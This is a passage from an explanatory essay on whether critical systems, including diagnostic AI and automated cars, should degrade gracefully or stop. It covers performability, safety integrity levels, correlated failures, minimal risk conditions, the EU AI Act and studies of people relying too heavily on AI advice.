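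To test whether people decline more gently than programs, experimenters would have to give the same changes to players and programs that started at the same level. They would also need to make the changes in small steps to see how suddenly each declined.

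## Whether gradual decline is safe enough for critical systems

Even a gradual decline may be unsafe in a job where mistakes kill people. Engineers who build aircraft computers and telephone networks have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. They use "graceful degradation" in its older sense of reduced service after a part breaks, and they can measure that service and specify it in advance. They also have a rival principle that a faulty machine should stop.

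### Measuring a reduced service

Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, uses a telephone network to show why engineers need a special measure. Suppose the network counts as working if it connects at least 70% of calls in a busy period. Engineers could measure its performance without faults and the probability that it stays at or above 70% (its reliability). Neither figure would reveal a fault that cuts service to 80%, because the first is measured when nothing is broken and the second counts 80% as working.

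Performability covers both. If Y is what the system accomplishes over a period of use, and B is a range of results that matters to the user, then:

Perf(B) = P(Y is in B)

| State of the network (invented figures) | Probability | Calls connected |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.90 | 99% |
| Some equipment broken | 0.08 | 80% |
| Most equipment broken | 0.02 | 30% |

This network's fault-free performance is 99% and its reliability is 98%. But the probability that it connects at least 95% of calls is only 90%, so in one busy period out of ten, a user who needs that level won't get it.

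In 1978, Beaudry proposed a related measure that counts work instead of time. As Meyer describes it, the mean time to failure becomes the "mean computation to failure". Suppose a processor does one unit of work an hour and lasts 1,000 hours on average, with the same risk of failing in every hour.

| Machine | Mean time to failure | Mean work before failure |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1,000 hours | 1,000 units |
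| Two processors running together | 1,500 hours | 2,000 units |
| One processor running, one switched off as a spare | 2,000 hours | 2,000 units |

When two processors run together, the first failure comes after 500 hours on average, by which time they have done 1,000 units of work. The remaining processor then does another 1,000 units at half their combined speed. A machine that runs one processor and keeps the other as a spare lasts longer, but it does no more work in total and takes twice as long to do the first 1,000 units.

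Meyer developed performability to evaluate aircraft control computers for NASA. If faults left them without enough capacity, these computers could drop tasks, starting with the least critical.

His definition includes a system's environment as well as its parts, so Y could be the share of snakes that the island program identifies correctly, including snakes from abroad. But the calculation needs a probability for each state of the environment. Engineers can estimate how often processors break by running many of them, but the hospital has no records of how often vipers arrive in shipping containers.

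Even its intended users were slow to adopt the measure. Hitt, Bridgman and Robinson, in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Aircraft Computing Systems*, found that it took much longer to learn than fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. In a 1995 abstract reproduced in ResiliNetsWiki's *Performability*, Meyer wrote that computer designers had largely yet to recognise its usefulness.

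### Specifying what remains guaranteed

Fault-tolerant machines also have a limit, because their designers usually assume that only a certain number of parts will fail at once. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) point out in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* that real failures sometimes exceed this limit, and the whole system may then become unavailable. They recommend graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance.

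In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) offer a way to specify what a program should do when some of its assumptions fail. Their relaxation lattice pairs each set of assumptions with the behaviour that is acceptable while those assumptions hold. If all of them hold, the program must meet its preferred specification. If some fail, it may also behave in ways that its designers tolerate but do not want. For example, a program that normally takes the oldest item from a queue might take the oldest unlocked item instead.

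The same method applies to a program that diagnoses 16 diseases. Suppose the program assumes that the patient has one of those diseases and that the laboratory results are complete. It is always allowed to name the correct disease, and the table lists what else it is allowed to do.

| Is the disease one of the 16? | Are the results complete? | What else the program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing else |
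| Yes | No | Name the correct family of diseases |
| No | Yes | Refer the patient, with a list of any dangerous results |
| No | No | Either of the above, or refer the patient without a list |

The program must never name a wrong disease. In practice no program could meet this requirement, so the designers would have to set a maximum error rate for each row.

McCarthy's cholera patient belongs in the third row. If his blood tests showed severe dehydration, the program could report the dehydration even though it contains no knowledge of cholera.

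The table also shows why the structure is a lattice rather than a single ranking. The second and third rows both fall between the first and the fourth, but they can't be ranked against each other. Missing results make the diagnosis vaguer, while a disease the system doesn't cover makes a diagnosis impossible. Lenat and Feigenbaum's hierarchy, which runs only from specialised to general, lacks this distinction.

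*Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems* objects that the lattice grows exponentially with the number of assumptions and that designers must specify a response for every point in it. Two assumptions give four cases, but 20 give 1,048,576. The paper proposes dividing the system into subsystems. If the 20 assumptions fell into five separate groups of four, designers would have to specify only 5 × 16 = 80 cases. But this works only if the groups do not affect one another.

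Deciding which requirements matter most also reduces the work. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* (Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka, 2017) deals with programs that cannot return to their full specification after a fault but can still satisfy a critical part of it.

A bigger problem for expert systems is working out which row applies. A program can check whether a laboratory result is missing, but it may not be able to tell that the disease is not one of the 16 it covers.

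### Stopping instead of continuing

The opposing principle is fail-stop design. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, describe a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. The rest of the system therefore never receives a wrong result and has to handle only missing output.

Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, adds that other processors must be able to detect that a processor has halted and read a protected part of its memory, which the failure leaves intact. A snake program would need equivalents of both. If it stopped, the doctor should be clearly told, rather than be shown the previous patient's result, and the specialist should still have the photograph, the time of the bite and a record of any treatment.

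Engineers can only approximate a fail-stop processor. One method is to run the same calculation on two processors and halt if the results differ. If each makes a random error once in 1,000 calculations, both will be wrong about once in a million, and even then they will seldom produce the same wrong result. But this does not protect against a mistake in the program itself, since both processors would make it. Two copies of the snake program would give the same answer about the foreign viper, because neither has had the kind of internal failure that fail-stop design is meant to catch.

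Stopping at a fault and degrading gracefully can also work together. If each processor in an aircraft computer halts at its first fault, those still running can determine how much capacity is left and drop the least critical tasks, so the computer as a whole degrades gracefully.

### When stopping is better

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program has become less accurate because its cases have changed. As before, an error costs 100, and a referral costs 10 by day and 60 at night. If the program warns the doctor about its reduced accuracy, she checks every answer, which costs 2 and catches three quarters of the errors.

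| Policy | Expected cost by day | Expected cost at night |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and refer every case | 10 | 60 |
| Continue with 20% errors, no warning | 20 | 20 |
| Continue with 20% errors and a warning | 7 | 7 |
| Continue with 40% errors, no warning | 40 | 40 |
| Continue with 40% errors and a warning | 12 | 12 |

By day, stopping the program is better than letting it run through an undetected decline of either size. If the program gives a warning, continuing is better for the smaller decline, but stopping is still better for the larger one. At night, delay is so harmful that even a program with a 40% error rate and no warning is better than no program.

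Whether a critical system should decline gradually or stop depends on whether it can stop safely, whether anyone can detect the decline, and how much harm a delay would do. An aircraft's control computer cannot stop in mid-flight, so it has to keep its most important functions running. A program that plans routine treatment can usually stop and wait for a doctor. MYCIN's advice on cholera was a clear case for stopping, because a doctor could have treated the patient instead and the program gave no sign that anything was wrong.

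A designer also has to choose between stopping and continuing before knowing how large the decline will be. With the daytime figures, if the error rate could be either 20% or 40%, stopping is safer when the program cannot give a warning. If the program can give a warning, continuing saves 3 at the 20% rate and loses 2 at the 40% rate, so the choice depends on which rate is more likely.

### Safety integrity levels

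Industries that build critical systems often start from a tolerable rate of failure. Many of their standards define safety integrity levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous functions. Lohn gives these approximate rates for IEC 61508, a standard used across industries:

| Level | Continuous use | Occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 1 failure in 10 uses |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 100 uses |
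| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1,000 uses |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 10,000 uses |

Aviation's levels start lower, at about one failure in 1,000 hours, and go up to one in a billion. Lohn warns against treating these levels as only failure rates, because some standards state that software errors can't be quantified this way. He uses the rates to give designers a rough idea of what they face.

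Consider a vision system that classifies ten images a second and must fail no more than once in 1,000 hours:

images in 1,000 hours = 10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36,000,000

accuracy required = 1 − 1/36,000,000 ≈ 0.99999997

A classifier with 99% accuracy would make 360 mistakes an hour if it processed ten images a second. To make only one mistake in 1,000 hours, it would have to classify just one image every ten hours. The lowest safety level for cars is 1,000 times stricter than one mistake in 1,000 hours. These figures are for familiar images, so a system could fail the standard without ever leaving its domain.

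The calculation assumes that every misclassified image is a failure. A car that misreads one image gets another a tenth of a second later and may do nothing wrong in between. If errors were independent and occurred in 1% of images, the chance of ten in a row would be one in 10²⁰. But ten consecutive images of the same road are nearly identical, so a network that does not recognise an object in the first will often miss it in the rest. The requirement for each image is probably less strict than Lohn's figure, but calculating the difference requires knowing how the errors cluster.

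The levels for occasional use show how much graceful degradation can help. Suppose a snake program never makes a mistake on local snakes but is always wrong about foreign ones. It could meet level 4 only if no more than one case in 10,000 were a foreign snake. If it identified nine in ten foreign snakes correctly, it could meet the level with ten times as many. This calculation depends on estimating how often unfamiliar cases occur, which is also a problem for Lohn's proposal to set a requirement for each degree of unfamiliarity.

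The car industry chooses a safety level by rating a failure's severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily someone can control it. A life-threatening failure in a common situation gets level B if a driver can easily correct it, but level D, the strictest, if correction is difficult or impossible. Removing the driver can therefore make the requirement stricter even though the component is the same. Restricting the car to dry, sunny places can make the requirement less strict because some dangerous situations become rare.

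### Independent components and shared causes

A system can be more reliable than its parts. Lohn notes that the car industry's rules allow two sufficiently independent level B components to meet a level D requirement together, and a level A and a level B component to meet level C. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one obstacle in a million.

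Now suppose 1% of obstacles appear in heavy snow, which raises each sensor's miss rate to one in ten. Within each kind of weather, the sensors' misses are still independent.

| Weather | Share of obstacles | Each sensor misses | Both miss | Joint misses per million obstacles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Heavy snow | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

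Each sensor misses only about 0.2% of obstacles overall. Multiplying the two rates gives about four joint misses per million obstacles, but the actual figure is 101. All but one of these occur in snow, when the backup is least reliable and most needed.

For the snake program, a venom test would be a better second component than another program trained on the same photographs, because a misleading head shape would not affect the test. To certify such a combination, testers would have to measure how often both parts fail together under each likely kind of shift, rather than rely on separate failure rates measured inside the domain.

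A shared cause can also affect many copies of a system at once. Lohn observes that human operators differ from one another, which makes them less likely to all fail in the same way. If a power cut turned off all of a city's traffic lights, human drivers would respond in various ways, while hundreds of automated cars running the same software might all stop. Even if each car stopped safely, together they could block ambulances.

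### How an automated car stops

Regulators have worked out the idea of a safe stop in most detail for automated driving. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive. According to an EU text on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only it can manage every situation reasonably expected within that domain.

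If an automated car has to abandon a trip, its system performs a fallback to bring it to a minimal risk condition. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes this as basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) gives two definitions from that year. The January definition was a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", while the June definition made the more modest claim that it is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

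BSI's reasons for ending a trip include mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system and departure from the operational design domain. Ending the trip is therefore the response to both faults and leaving the domain. A car usually has a sensor for low brake pressure, but it may have none for a road layout its designers never considered.

The car must also keep driving itself until it has stopped. At 108 km/h, braking gently at 3 metres per second squared, it takes 10 seconds and 150 metres to come to rest. A system that processes ten images a second must interpret another 100 in that time, possibly in the same snow that triggered the stop. Reaching the hard shoulder takes longer. A safe stop therefore depends on some graceful degradation, because the system must still work well enough to carry it out.

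International standards allow for differences in how much a vehicle can still do. ISO (2024) classifies stopping manoeuvres, from a straight stop or a stop within the lane to a stop on the shoulder, and gives principles for choosing between them. A car that can brake but not steer can only make a straight stop. The standard does not cover methods for detecting that the car should stop.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must make a documented case that their system is safe. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but an official quoted in The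 Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* said they would take effect in January 2027.

Documents from the drafting process use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the end of a fallback. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, describes a car that is fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the car can still do. These places are not equally safe, and stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than driving on slowly.

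SAE, the engineering body whose levels of automation the industry uses, raised this problem in April 2026. One of its proposals, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. SAE also pointed out, in a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers had to report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place, which the draft did not define. Under such rules, a car that stopped on a railway crossing might not appear in the statistics.

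### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It says developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The Act's introductory text describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to interrupt its operation safely when something abnormal happens or it operates outside set boundaries.

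This allows both principles and covers unfamiliar conditions as well as broken parts. But the article does not set a failure rate or specify how gradual a decline should be, so developers and standards bodies will have to decide what "as resilient as possible" means for each use. The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation.

Article 15 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

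### Whether people notice the edge

In many safety arguments, the user counts as an independent component. Suppose the snake program is wrong in 5% of cases, and the doctor, working alone, would catch nine in ten of those errors. Together they should be wrong in only 0.5% of cases. But if seeing the program's answer leads her to accept 70% of its errors, her judgment is no longer independent, and the rate rises to 3.5% even though her knowledge is the same.

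In an experiment published in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a business problem deliberately chosen to be beyond the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

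GPT-4 is now old, and a current model might well solve that problem, but the result still matters because of how the consultants behaved. They were skilled and working in their own field, and many of their colleagues without AI got the answer right, so the necessary knowledge was available. But they had no sign that this task was different from the others. However, a single task chosen to mislead the model cannot show how often people make this mistake in ordinary work.

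Training users does not necessarily solve the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others. The trial was small and the errors were deliberate, but the doctors knew that such models make mistakes and had been trained to evaluate their output.

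These results suggest that a gradual decline is not necessarily safer than a sudden one. A program that diagnosed a car with measles would lose its user's trust at once, but one whose accuracy fell from 95% to 70% would still be right most of the time, and each correct answer would give a doctor another reason to stop checking. Unless the program also reported lower confidence or gave a separate warning, she might not notice the decline until a patient was harmed.

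The hospital could ask her to write down her own identification before she sees the program's. This takes longer, and it won't help if she makes the same mistake as the program about the foreign viper. But it keeps the two judgments separate, and if they disagree, she has a reason to call the specialist.
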